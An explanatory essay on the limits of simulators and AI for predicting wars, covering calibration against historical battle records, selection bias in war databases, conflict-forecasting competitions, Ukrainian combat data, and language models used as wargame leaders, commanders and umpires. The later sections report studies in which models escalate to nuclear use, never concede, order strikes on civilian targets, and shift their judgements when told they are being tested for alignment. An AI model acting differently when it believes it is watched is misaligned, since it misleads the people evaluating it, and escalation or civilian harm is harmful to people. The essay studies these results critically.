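Even among engagements, a missile shot suits simulator training much better than a brigade's attack on a town. Engineers can fire missiles at target drones and correct the simulator after each shot. But they can't measure in peacetime how well defenders will shoot when in real danger, which made a large difference in the battles Rowland studied.

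Armies can test many parts of a campaign separately. An exercise can show how long a second brigade takes to reach the front and how much fuel it uses, and an AI could learn both quite reliably. But whether the brigade's arrival breaks the enemy's defence depends on what the enemy has done in the meantime, and the army finds out only once, after weeks of fighting. Correcting the model after 21 test flights took less than a year, while few armies fight 21 comparable campaigns in a century.

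Governments sometimes make similar decisions twice, but rarely under similar conditions. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz after the American attack of 2026 but not after the one of 2025, and the two attacks differed in several ways. An engineer testing a racing drone could change one thing at a time and fly again to see its effect.

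## Can historical records correct what a simulator gets wrong?

Engineers corrected the racing drone Swift's simulator with data from real flights. An army can't fight a war to correct its simulator, so it has to rely on records of past wars. Modellers use these records to calibrate a simulator by adjusting its uncertain numbers until its results match the records.

### How calibration works

Modellers first choose which numbers to adjust, such as the share of soldiers who fire their weapons in battle, and set a plausible range for each. They run the simulator with the forces that fought a real battle, compare the simulated losses with the recorded ones, change the numbers and run it again. A computer can repeat this many thousands of times. A more careful version keeps every combination of numbers that produces losses close to the recorded ones, which shows how much the numbers can vary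 and still fit the record.

Historical records often can't show which of a simulator's settings are right, because different settings can produce the same outcome. Suppose that 100 defenders each have time to fire 60 shots and, according to the record, they hit 60 attackers. The simulator matches the record if everyone fires and 1% of the shots hit, but it also matches if only 20 defenders fire and 5% of their shots hit. The two settings give different results if better sergeants get every defender to fire. Under the first, nothing changes because everyone is already firing, while under the second, the number of hits rises from 60 to 300.

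A new kind of measurement can be more useful than a longer list of battles. Casualty records from a hundred more battles might not settle the question, but a count of the ammunition would, because the defenders fired 6,000 rounds in the first case and 1,200 in the second. The Kursk database includes daily ammunition use, but few other databases do.

Calibration also cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. If simulated soldiers never surrender, calibration can match a battle that ended in a mass surrender only by making the winner's weapons deadlier. Modellers can add a separate correction for the remaining error, as Swift's engineers did, but a correction learned from past battles may not hold for a different kind of battle.

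### How much history is there?

There have been about 100 wars between states since 1816. The Correlates of War project, whose list political scientists normally use, counts 95 up to 2007, using a threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. That is a small sample, and the wars fought with muskets may have little in common with those fought with drones.

Battles are more numerous. The best-known database, which Dupuy's organisation began and the US Army extended, describes about 660 land battles from 1600 to the 1980s. Most come from wars involving European countries, the United States or Israel. For many of the battles, historians have only rough totals for each side's strength and losses. Historians also rated which side had better leadership and morale, but they knew who had won. Their ratings may therefore reflect the result, and an AI that used them to predict the winner could be relying partly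 on the result itself.

A campaign model has far more unknowns than this. If each side has 50 types of weapon that can shoot at 50 types of target, the model needs 2,500 hit rates for each side, before accounting for range or weather. Even ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it was raining and whether the attacker achieved surprise, can combine in 1,024 ways. With 660 battles, many combinations would have no example.

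Modellers can get most of the hit rates from test ranges, so they need historical battles only for what a range can't measure, such as how soldiers behave when frightened. Data from a few hundred battles could help estimate a few such quantities, if the battles were comparable.

### When extra force looks useless

They usually aren't comparable, because the armies that attack with a large advantage in numbers differ from the armies that attack without one. In this invented example, extra force helps every army:

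| | Equal odds | Three to one | Effect of extra force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled armies' success rate | 70% | 90% | +20 points |
| Unskilled armies' success rate | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Share of attacks made by skilled armies | 90% | 10% | |
| Success rate in the records | 66% | 63% | −3 points |

Skilled armies are confident enough to attack at equal odds, while unskilled armies mostly wait until they have three times the enemy's strength. Skilled armies make 90% of the attacks at equal odds but only 10% of those at three to one. Their attacks succeed 70% of the time at equal odds and 90% at three to one, compared with 30% and 60% for unskilled armies. The success rate in the records is therefore 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66% at equal odds and 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 60% = 63% at three to one.

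Calibrating an accurate simulator to historical records can make it worse if the modeller doesn't account for skill. Suppose the simulator correctly gives an even mixture of skilled and unskilled armies a 50% chance of success with equal forces and a 75% chance with a three-to-one advantage. Calibrating it to the records without accounting for skill reduces the estimated benefit of the extra force from 25 percentage points to slightly below zero.

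In the invented archive of brigade attacks, the solution was to compare attacks on equally strong defences. The equivalent here would be to compare equally skilled armies, but nobody has a direct measurement of skill. Dupuy's CEV can't be used as one because analysts calculate it from battle results. Even an independent rating would have to be very accurate. If a rating classified 80% of skilled armies and 80% of unskilled ones correctly, extra force would still appear to add only 0.3 points for the armies rated skilled and 3 points for those rated unskilled. Most of the armies rated skilled that attacked at three to one would be misclassified unskilled armies.

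The modeller could look for attacks in which the ratio of attackers to defenders changed by accident, for instance because a flood stopped half the attackers from crossing a river, but there are few of these. It may be wiser to use the records to adjust only the parts of a simulator that don't rest on good physical measurements.

### Which wars get into the records

The list of wars is also biased, because governments don't fight every war they could. War harms both sides, so if two governments agree about how a war would end, both should prefer to reach a similar settlement without fighting. Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why governments sometimes fight instead of settling.

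*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) uses a version of Fearon's example in which two countries divide $100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side $20. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each country, so both do better with any division that gives each more than $30.

Fearon identified two main reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. First, each government knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has a reason to bluff. Second, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, especially if one is growing stronger and could demand more later.

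Gartzke took the first reason further. If both governments know that one has better tanks, the weaker one will offer more in negotiations, so the tanks won't cause a war. A war starts when at least one side misjudges what the other will accept, and researchers who know no more than the governments can't see the mistake in advance either. Gartzke expected researchers to become fairly good at predicting crises, but little better than chance at predicting which ones would become wars.

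If this is right, the records overrepresent wars whose results were hard to predict. Suppose half of all small states would win 40% of wars against a large neighbour, and the other half would win 10%, for reasons the neighbour can't see. If the weaker half give in without fighting, small states will win 40% of the wars in the records. The correct figure for a small state chosen at random is 25%. An AI that learned from the records would overestimate the strength of small states, because the records leave out the ones that gave in.

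One of several good replies to Gartzke concerns his mathematics. In *Testing War in the Error Term*, Coletta and Gartzke (2003) acknowledge that the original proof contains a mistake. Gartzke had argued that a government unsure of its opponent's costs would make a demand that the average opponent would only just accept, so war and peace would be equally likely. But a smaller demand can be better for the government. Suppose the opponent's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. The average opponent would just accept a demand for $70 of the $100, and half of all opponents would fight. A demand for $60 would earn the government $52.50 on average instead of $50, and only a quarter of opponents would fight.

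If the opponent's cost could be as high as $50, the best demand would be $65 and the risk of war 30%. So the risk can vary between types of crisis, and an AI could in principle learn how it varies, even if it couldn't tell which particular crisis would end in war. But Coletta and Gartzke think that correcting the mistake makes large samples less useful for testing such theories than they had seemed.

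Another reply is that wars over broken trust don't require disagreement about who would win, so the outcomes of some could be easy to predict. Gartzke answered that such a war would have to go on until one side could no longer fight, which should make governments avoid it. Even if he is right that such wars are rare, they may not be rare in the databases. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, and long wars between great powers supply a large share of the recorded battles.

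Gartzke also assumed that governments' beliefs are right on average. Russia's plan to complete its invasion of Ukraine in ten days suggests that a government can be badly overconfident, and an outsider might sometimes see why. An AI with secret information from both sides could do even better, as Gartzke acknowledged.

His argument is about how wars begin, so it doesn't settle how well an AI could learn what happens once fighting starts. But commanders also choose which battles to fight. A defender who expects to lose badly will often retreat, so the battle that would have been easiest to predict never takes place.

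### What machine learning has predicted

Public information helps predict the results of confrontations. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) used machine learning to predict how militarised disputes between states ended. These are disputes in which a state threatens, displays or uses force, and most stop short of war. The standard measure of relative power, the capability ratio, was barely better than random guessing. The score that Carroll and Kenkel built from the same underlying data was about ten times better.

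An improvement ten times as large as a tiny one can still leave a great deal of uncertainty. But the gain required no new data, so the old measure failed partly because of how researchers had combined the facts. The score predicts the outcomes of disputes that occurred, between states with the armies they had, so it doesn't show how a dispute would have ended if one state had doubled its army.

The most demanding recent test of machine learning was a competition to predict how many people would die in armed conflicts involving at least one government. It was organised by VIEWS, a conflict early-warning system run by researchers in Oslo and Uppsala. The organisers' paper, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, set out the rules and described the models before the results were known. Thirteen teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast deaths for each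 month from July 2024 to June 2025. Some made forecasts by country, and others by squares about 55 kilometres wide in Africa and the Middle East.

Each forecast was a range of possible numbers with probabilities, and the main score compared the whole range with the number y that the database later recorded:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of at most x deaths, and 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose a country has an even chance of zero deaths or 100. A forecaster who predicts zero with certainty will score either 0 or 100, averaging 50. One who gives each result a 50% chance will score 0.5² × 100 = 25 either way. Forecasters therefore score better when they report their uncertainty.

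The organisers also entered some very simple methods. One, which they called Conflictology, takes the number of deaths in each of the past 12 months and treats all 12 as equally likely for every future month. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), it was leading at both the country and the local level in February 2025, more than halfway through the competition.

By the end, a team from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich had the best local forecasts among the contributions, as Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) report in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*. "Contributions" may not include the organisers' simple methods, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the team overtook Conflictology. Mittermaier and colleagues also give scores for earlier years, from models that had data only up to the previous October:

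| Year | Munich team's main model | Always forecast zero | Past 12 months, including neighbouring squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.147 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.123 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.928 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.131 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 0.250 |

The model scored best every year, but only 1% to 12% better than forecasting no deaths anywhere. Always forecasting zero is hard to beat because fewer than 0.4% of the squares have any deaths in an average month. Mittermaier and colleagues tested simulated forecasts of varying quality and concluded that small differences in the score probably reflect substantial differences in usefulness. It is more worrying that none of these methods came close to anticipating the number of deaths in the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which is the main reason scores were so much worse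 in 2021 and 2022.

The model was better at predicting where people would die than when. It gave one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than a 99% chance of no deaths, and then serious violence broke out there. Hegre and colleagues report that in an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. Some beat a simple baseline, and PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* concludes that there is a real signal over a period of months, but probably also a ceiling on how well any model can do.

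Much of the signal is that violence continues where it is already happening. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border of Kenya and Somalia, where the VIEWS forecast for early 2023 looked like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. The forecast showed 19 squares with more than seven deaths each, but only seven squares had that many deaths. The paper promotes a rival model, which predicted eight such squares, so the example may be unusually favorable to that model.

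*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a model that forecasts conflict using only the pattern of past violence, with no political or economic data. It still outperformed the 2020 version of VIEWS on the main measure for three types of violence. But because HydraNet doesn't include government policies, it can't estimate what would happen if a government changed one.

### Onset, deaths and victory

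An AI can be good at forecasting deaths in a war but poor at forecasting the start of one, because the two tasks rely on different evidence. During a war, last month's deaths are a good guide to next month's. Before a war starts, there are no deaths to extrapolate from, and the decision to fight may depend on what two governments secretly believe about each other. Hegre and colleagues found that even sophisticated models tend to miss outbreaks of conflict in peaceful places.

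Neither task requires predicting who will win. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) gives 57,166 recorded deaths in Ukraine and 10,243 in Russia between August 2024 and July 2025. These figures count deaths by location, not by side, so the total for Ukraine includes many Russian soldiers. A model could have forecast both numbers perfectly without any information about which army was advancing.

Such forecasts are probably best used to prepare aid and decide where to look more closely. PRIO's annual report for 2025, *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), lists the British, German and Canadian governments among the users. Canada's defence department has also started its own competition to forecast deaths, and is asking entrants for explanations as well as numbers. But an explanation of a model's forecast is not evidence of what caused the violence. For example, the explanation may be that the model relied heavily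 on last month's deaths, which doesn't show why the war is being fought.

### Battlefield data from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced much denser records than any earlier war. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs holds millions of images of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors. Developers use these images to train AI to recognise targets. Ukraine's defence ministry says the resulting systems analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time.

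Britain became the first foreign country to get access to Ukraine's combat images, under an agreement signed in August 2026. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British defence companies will be able to train AI on the images, though the data can't leave Ukraine's platform. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes a separate service, the Dataroom, where Ukrainian companies can train and check their own algorithms. According to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026), the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage, all from the war in Ukraine.

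The footage is excellent data for an AI that must spot a tank under a camouflage net. It could also correct a simulator at the engagement level. If the footage comes with flight records, modellers could measure how often a type of drone reaches its target in rain, or how long a vehicle survives near the front. Unlike results from a test range, these measurements would include the effects of real fear and exhaustion.

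An army could even run experiments by randomly assigning drone crews one of two versions of its targeting software and comparing how often crews hit their targets with each. Crews fly so many similar missions that the difference would soon be clear, and random assignment would keep crew skill from biasing the comparison.

The footage contains much less about why anything happened. A picture of an advancing tank doesn't show its crew's orders, how much fuel was left or whether the attack was a feint. Soldiers hiding in cellars may never appear, and a called-off attack leaves no explosion to film. Drone crews also point their cameras where they expect to find the enemy, so an AI trained on the footage could wrongly learn that nearly every treeline hides a vehicle.

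Records of losses are a particular problem because each side has reason to understate its own losses and exaggerate the enemy's. Ukraine's drone units earn points for strikes they can confirm on video and exchange the points for equipment. This should improve the evidence for successful strikes, but it gives crews less reason to document failed ones, and two crews may film the same burning tank and both claim it.

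Such errors can badly distort a calibrated model. Suppose two equal armies each lose 1,000 soldiers, but one reports 500 losses of its own and 2,000 enemy losses. A modeller who trusted that army's figures would conclude that its soldiers were four times as effective as the enemy's. Under Lanchester's square law, being four times as effective has the same effect as having twice as many soldiers, so the simulator would predict a draw against an enemy twice the army's size.

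Public databases avoid some of this by not relying on one army's claims, but they mostly depend on news reports. Mittermaier and colleagues judge the details of recorded events accurate enough for local monthly forecasts. It is much harder to know how much violence goes unreported, and the share probably varies from place to place.

The data also go out of date quickly. In 2023 a radio jammer could protect a vehicle from many attack drones. From 2024 both sides flew growing numbers of drones controlled through long fibre-optic cables instead of by radio, so jamming didn't affect them. An AI with only the 2023 records would have had good evidence that jammers protect vehicles and would have recommended them against drones they couldn't stop. New footage can reveal a change like this within weeks, if somebody notices that the old records no longer apply.

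The number of campaigns grows much more slowly than the amount of video. All the footage of Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023 covers a single campaign, and it can't show how the earlier, more concentrated attack that the Americans had wanted would have gone, because that attack never happened.

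## Do language models decide as real leaders and commanders would?

Footage from Ukraine shows what happened to a tank but rarely why a commander sent it forward. A simulator has to generate those decisions. Scripted commanders follow crude rules, and agents trained by reinforcement learning do whatever wins in the simulator, which may be nothing like what a cautious or frightened person would do. Human players are more realistic, but they are expensive, and they can't replay the same crisis a thousand times as if it were new because they remember earlier attempts.

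Language models seem to offer a way around this. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, including memoirs, histories and military doctrine, so a model can respond in words to a situation that no programmer foresaw. Researchers use these models as players who lead a country, as commanders who choose targets, and as umpires who decide what each move achieves. A simulated leader or commander is realistic only if the model has learned from text how people decide under pressure. A model acting as umpire must also predict correctly what would happen next.

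### Nuclear crises without people

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early experiments, both from 2024, that had worrying results. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models lead invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

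In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) let models play much longer games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals, the fear of a first strike and a plot to overthrow the government.

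On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time, and the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more drastic one to represent an accident.

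Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The one exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. In 76% of the games, a model threatened a strategic attack, for instance on the enemy's cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that an accident escalated into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing.

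| Model | Games in which it reached tactical use | Games in which it reached strategic threats | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most between scenarios. It rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and the other models beat it every time. With a deadline, it reached the tactical level in every game and usually won. Payne suggests that training made it reluctant to escalate, but that certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

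The 95% figure may slightly overstate how many games included a real nuclear strike, because Payne counts every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on his scale, and two of the actions above it are threats. The rules matter more, because after each turn territory moved towards whichever side had taken the more drastic action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. The victory conditions did not take deaths into account. The models were given descriptions of the actions without their numerical values, but they could see how the territory changed. Some prompts also pushed the models hard to act, and the one for the first-strike scenario included the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction".

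A model that used nuclear weapons in these games may therefore just have been playing well, as Eurisko was when it sank its own damaged ships. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned, probably correctly under the rules, that it would certainly lose without a nuclear strike.

### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected the same in their game about a border dispute between two countries, Red and Blue. Their players set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list. In the first version, the two countries tested or displayed nuclear weapons but found a way out of the crisis. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war, this time without any nuclear display. In the third version, they gave Red the explicit aim of resolving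 the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

This suggests that the aims written into a game cause the escalation. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in both the aims and the form of the moves. They say they don't know which difference mattered.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training texts. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or stop a nuclear war after the first few strikes. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because a threat deters only if the enemy believes it. The doubts that officials express in private rarely appear in the training texts. A model would therefore learn to see governments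 as much more warlike than the people inside them do.

Both explanations could be right. A model might have learned from a lot of writing about coercion but use it only when instructed to win a game. League and Dawson's peaceful games therefore don't refute Panda and Reddie.

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one fixed version of a model and one scenario. The game would assign the players' aims in some runs and let them choose their own in others. Players would either pick moves from a list or write them freely. A few hundred runs would cover all four combinations. If the model escalated only when the game assigned the aims, the design of the game would be the main cause. If it escalated in all four combinations, the cause would more likely be the model or the scenario.

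That experiment would not show where a model's tendency came from, because every run would use the same model. Testing Panda and Reddie's explanation would require two versions of a model that differ only in their training texts. Researchers could train one version on many more accounts of compromise and tolerable defeat, then have both play the same four games. If the texts matter, the two versions should behave differently.

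Including nuclear weapons in a list of options doesn't by itself make models use them. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, the models picked one of five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. They chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers, but chose a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

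The contrast with Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because his figure is a share of games and theirs is a share of answers. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The difference between that and 95% would have to come from the rules and prompts of his games, or from the momentum of a long crisis.

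In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same game in different languages. The models advised a country on the last move, when it could launch a nuclear weapon that guaranteed victory and its opponent could not retaliate. In the version where the country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a separate test with the same English prompt, it recommended launching in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

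The rules of the game can't explain that difference, so it must come from something the model had learned. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on the victims. That can't fully explain it, because this model's launches also fell to zero in French. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, so rewarding a launch was apparently enough to make them do it.

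### One sentence about being tested

To find out whether a government would still attack if its chances of success were worse, an analyst needs a simulated leader that not only makes plausible moves but also follows a stable decision rule. Such a rule is a fixed relation between the facts of a situation and what the leader does. It can involve chance, since real leaders aren't perfectly predictable, but the probability of each action should change only when a relevant fact changes.

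Chupilkin (2026) checked this with 20 models in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*. Each model played a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost each as low or high, giving 32 combinations. Every model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times for each combination. Chupilkin then repeated everything with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, which brought the total to 12,800 judgements.

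The sentence cut the average willingness to start a war by 13.4 points, from 20.7 to 7.3. Willingness fell in all 20 models, by between 5.4 and 26.8 points.

The sentence also changed how much each fact mattered, so an analyst couldn't correct for its effect just by adding the points back. The table gives the effect of changing a fact from low to high, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of a model's scores), so that the lower scores in the second column don't distort the comparison.

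| Fact | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
| Domestic support | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Civilian victims | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Military victims | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

The chance of success carried the most weight in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims carried the most weight in 12 of them with it. This happened mainly because the weights on success and support fell. The change in the weight on civilian victims was small enough to be chance. An analyst who asked whether a low chance of success or heavy civilian losses would do more to deter this leader would get opposite answers from the two versions of the prompt.

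The models may have a stable rule in which being tested is one of the facts, but to use it an analyst would have to know how every detail of the wording affects the answer, and which wording corresponds to a real crisis. A prompt that describes a wargame may already look like a test. The added sentence also mentions human values, so the models may have read it partly as an instruction to be humane. Chupilkin can't separate these possibilities, and he doesn't conclude that any model was being deceptive.

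When Jensen and colleagues asked models the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. The difference could reflect real differences in policy, since the models sometimes cited a country's actual doctrine, or it could reflect a stereotype. Anyone claiming that "the model would escalate" therefore has to specify the version, the prompt, the language and the number of runs.

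### Simulated commanders

A model might also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In a set of Napoleonic wargames run by League and Dawson, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that does this would pass any test of whether it could reproduce the real war, but it would be useless for finding out what Napoleon would have done if, say, Russia had accepted his terms in 1811.

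Tests of models as battlefield commanders have mostly measured whether their orders are lawful and sensible. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three models, all now outdated. All three attacked civilian targets, but LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.90. An army that swapped one model for the other would therefore have changed how its simulated commander behaved, even if the simulated war stayed the same.

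Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *WARBENCH* from 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removing the names and discarding cases that the models seemed to remember. They scored nine models' decisions on targets, resources, timing and the protection of their own forces. The scores fell in difficult terrain and when one side greatly outnumbered the other. This is a reasonable way to test an adviser, but a high score shows only that a plan fits the researchers' criteria, not that it would have worked or that a real commander in that position would have chosen it.

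### AI umpires

An AI umpire can affect a simulated war even more than an AI player can. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites the wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin, who calls the umpire the "dominant player" because the umpire decides what happened in the game.

Epstein measured how much an umpire's rulings vary, using 378 actions from nine games about the aftermath of an AI security incident. Scripts supplied all the players' moves. Each player stated the odds that an action would succeed, the umpire turned those odds into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the rolls fixed, so any change in a result had to come from the umpire.

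How much freedom an AI umpire had mattered more than which AI was the umpire. When the umpire could adjust the number that the rulebook gave, running it again changed 3% to 6% of the results. When it set the number on its own, a second run changed 14% to 16%. Replacing one company's model with another's changed only about three percentage points more than rerunning the same model, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference.

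Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the number of successful actions changed by only eight, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. A single action can decide a campaign, so two umpires with nearly the same success rate could produce very different wars. One of the game's published findings was based on 15 rulings, and every re-run changed how often that finding appeared.

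Epstein measured whether the rulings were consistent, not whether they were right. A rulebook can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, as was the guide that overrated the US Army's tank destroyers. Epstein also reviews earlier research, which found that AI judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and text that resembles their own. An AI umpire in a wargame might therefore favour a player that writes long orders or runs on the same model as the umpire.

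Human umpires have biases too, and some make things up when they run out of time. Epstein's experiment had no human umpires, so it can't show whether they are better or worse than language models.

### Which people should a model resemble?

Researchers call models "escalatory" but rarely have a good human standard to compare them with. Jensen and colleagues, for example, have no human answers to their questions. They point out that experts can disagree sharply, so a fair standard would need answers from a wide range of people.

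Lamparth and colleagues did use experts, which is an improvement. But experts in a game, unlike leaders in a war, know that nobody will die, that the game will end in a few hours and that doing nothing would be dull. League and Dawson note that wargames give human players a strong bias towards action. Comparing a model with experts understates how aggressive it is relative to real leaders if the experts are more aggressive than those leaders, and overstates it if the experts are more cautious than leaders whose own survival is at stake.

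Real crises are a better standard, but few of them involved a serious risk of nuclear war. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. The period inspired the two states in Payne's games, yet his models never conceded anything. This is good evidence that the models, under his rules, didn't behave like Kennedy and Khrushchev. But the comparison uses only one crisis, and Payne's scenarios often included a warning that backing down would be disastrous.

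Payne also suggests that history may make people look more restrained than they are. No war between great powers has gone nuclear since 1945, but that may partly be luck. If so, a model that never used nuclear weapons would match the record and still underestimate the danger.

Agreement between models and human games doesn't establish that models decide as real leaders would, either. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes model runs in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most crises ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. Its author reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises and political analysis. That is mildly reassuring, but the exercises and the models may share assumptions, since the people who design such exercises have read much of the literature that developers use to train models.

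In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that language models will ever replace human players in games that depend on open discussion. People hold grudges, prefer some colleagues to others, forget things and want to survive. Models also draw on far more information than even the best-informed expert, which makes them less realistic. Developers could address some of this by limiting what a model knows or telling it to distrust an ally. But nobody could check whether these adjustments were right, because nobody knows how much a tired president forgets or which advice a grudge leads a general to ignore.

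Green's role-play experiments with students suggest a more practical test, which is whether a group makes the same decision as the parties to a real conflict did. Players can pass it without thinking like leaders. Language models could take the same test, provided the conflicts weren't in their training texts.

### What many runs can and can't provide

Even an unrealistic player can be useful if it plays fast enough. League and Dawson estimate that AI players could complete hundreds of games in hours, while human players need months to complete dozens. Researchers can also record every move and restart the same crisis with one thing changed. Chupilkin could test all 32 combinations of facts on every model, which is more repetition than a group of generals would accept. Jensen and colleagues could change the country involved in a crisis and keep everything else the same.

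Researchers can assign a deadline or a new weapon at random, as in any simulator, which avoids the distortions in historical records. But they measure its effect on a language model, not on a real leader. League and Dawson compare a model's bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes every steak seem heavier however often the butcher weighs it. If a model escalates in half of 1,000 runs, its true rate is probably within about three percentage points of 50%. If real leaders would escalate one time in ten, that estimate is precise but about 40 percentage points too high.

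Using several different models helps to reveal only the biases they don't share, and they may share some because most developers train on much of the same public text.

Exploration is a more promising use, because a strange move can be worth considering even if it is unlikely. Suppose that in three of 500 runs, a model playing Iran left the Strait of Hormuz open to friendly ships and used drones to stop the rest. Those three runs would be almost no evidence of how likely the move was. Planners could still have used them to ask whether Iran had the drones, and whether closing the strait would really hurt its own exports. Experts can check both without trusting the model's judgement. Panda and Reddie similarly want models to help people write scenarios, anticipate an enemy's responses and sort through hundreds of pages of notes after a game.

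League and Dawson see a further reason to study AI players. Governments are likely to consult language models in future crises, and people and AI systems may then make decisions together. In a simulation of such a crisis, the model would fill its own role rather than stand in for a person, so the designers would need the same version, prompts and documents that the government uses.

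## Which errors would remain with better AI and more computing power?

Language models and the computers that run simulators improve every few months, so some errors in today's simulated wars will disappear without anyone learning more about war. Others will last until someone gets better data from real fighting, and a few may remain even then. It makes sense to sort errors by whether computing power, data or better reasoning would reduce them.

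### Errors that AI can already reduce

A simulator's code may not do what its designers intended. An AI can write a second version of the program from the same description and run both on the same battles, so that any difference points to a fault in one of them. Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*, rewrote a small combat model in another programming language and found a subtle fault in which rounding errors could affect the outcome after 3,278 steps.

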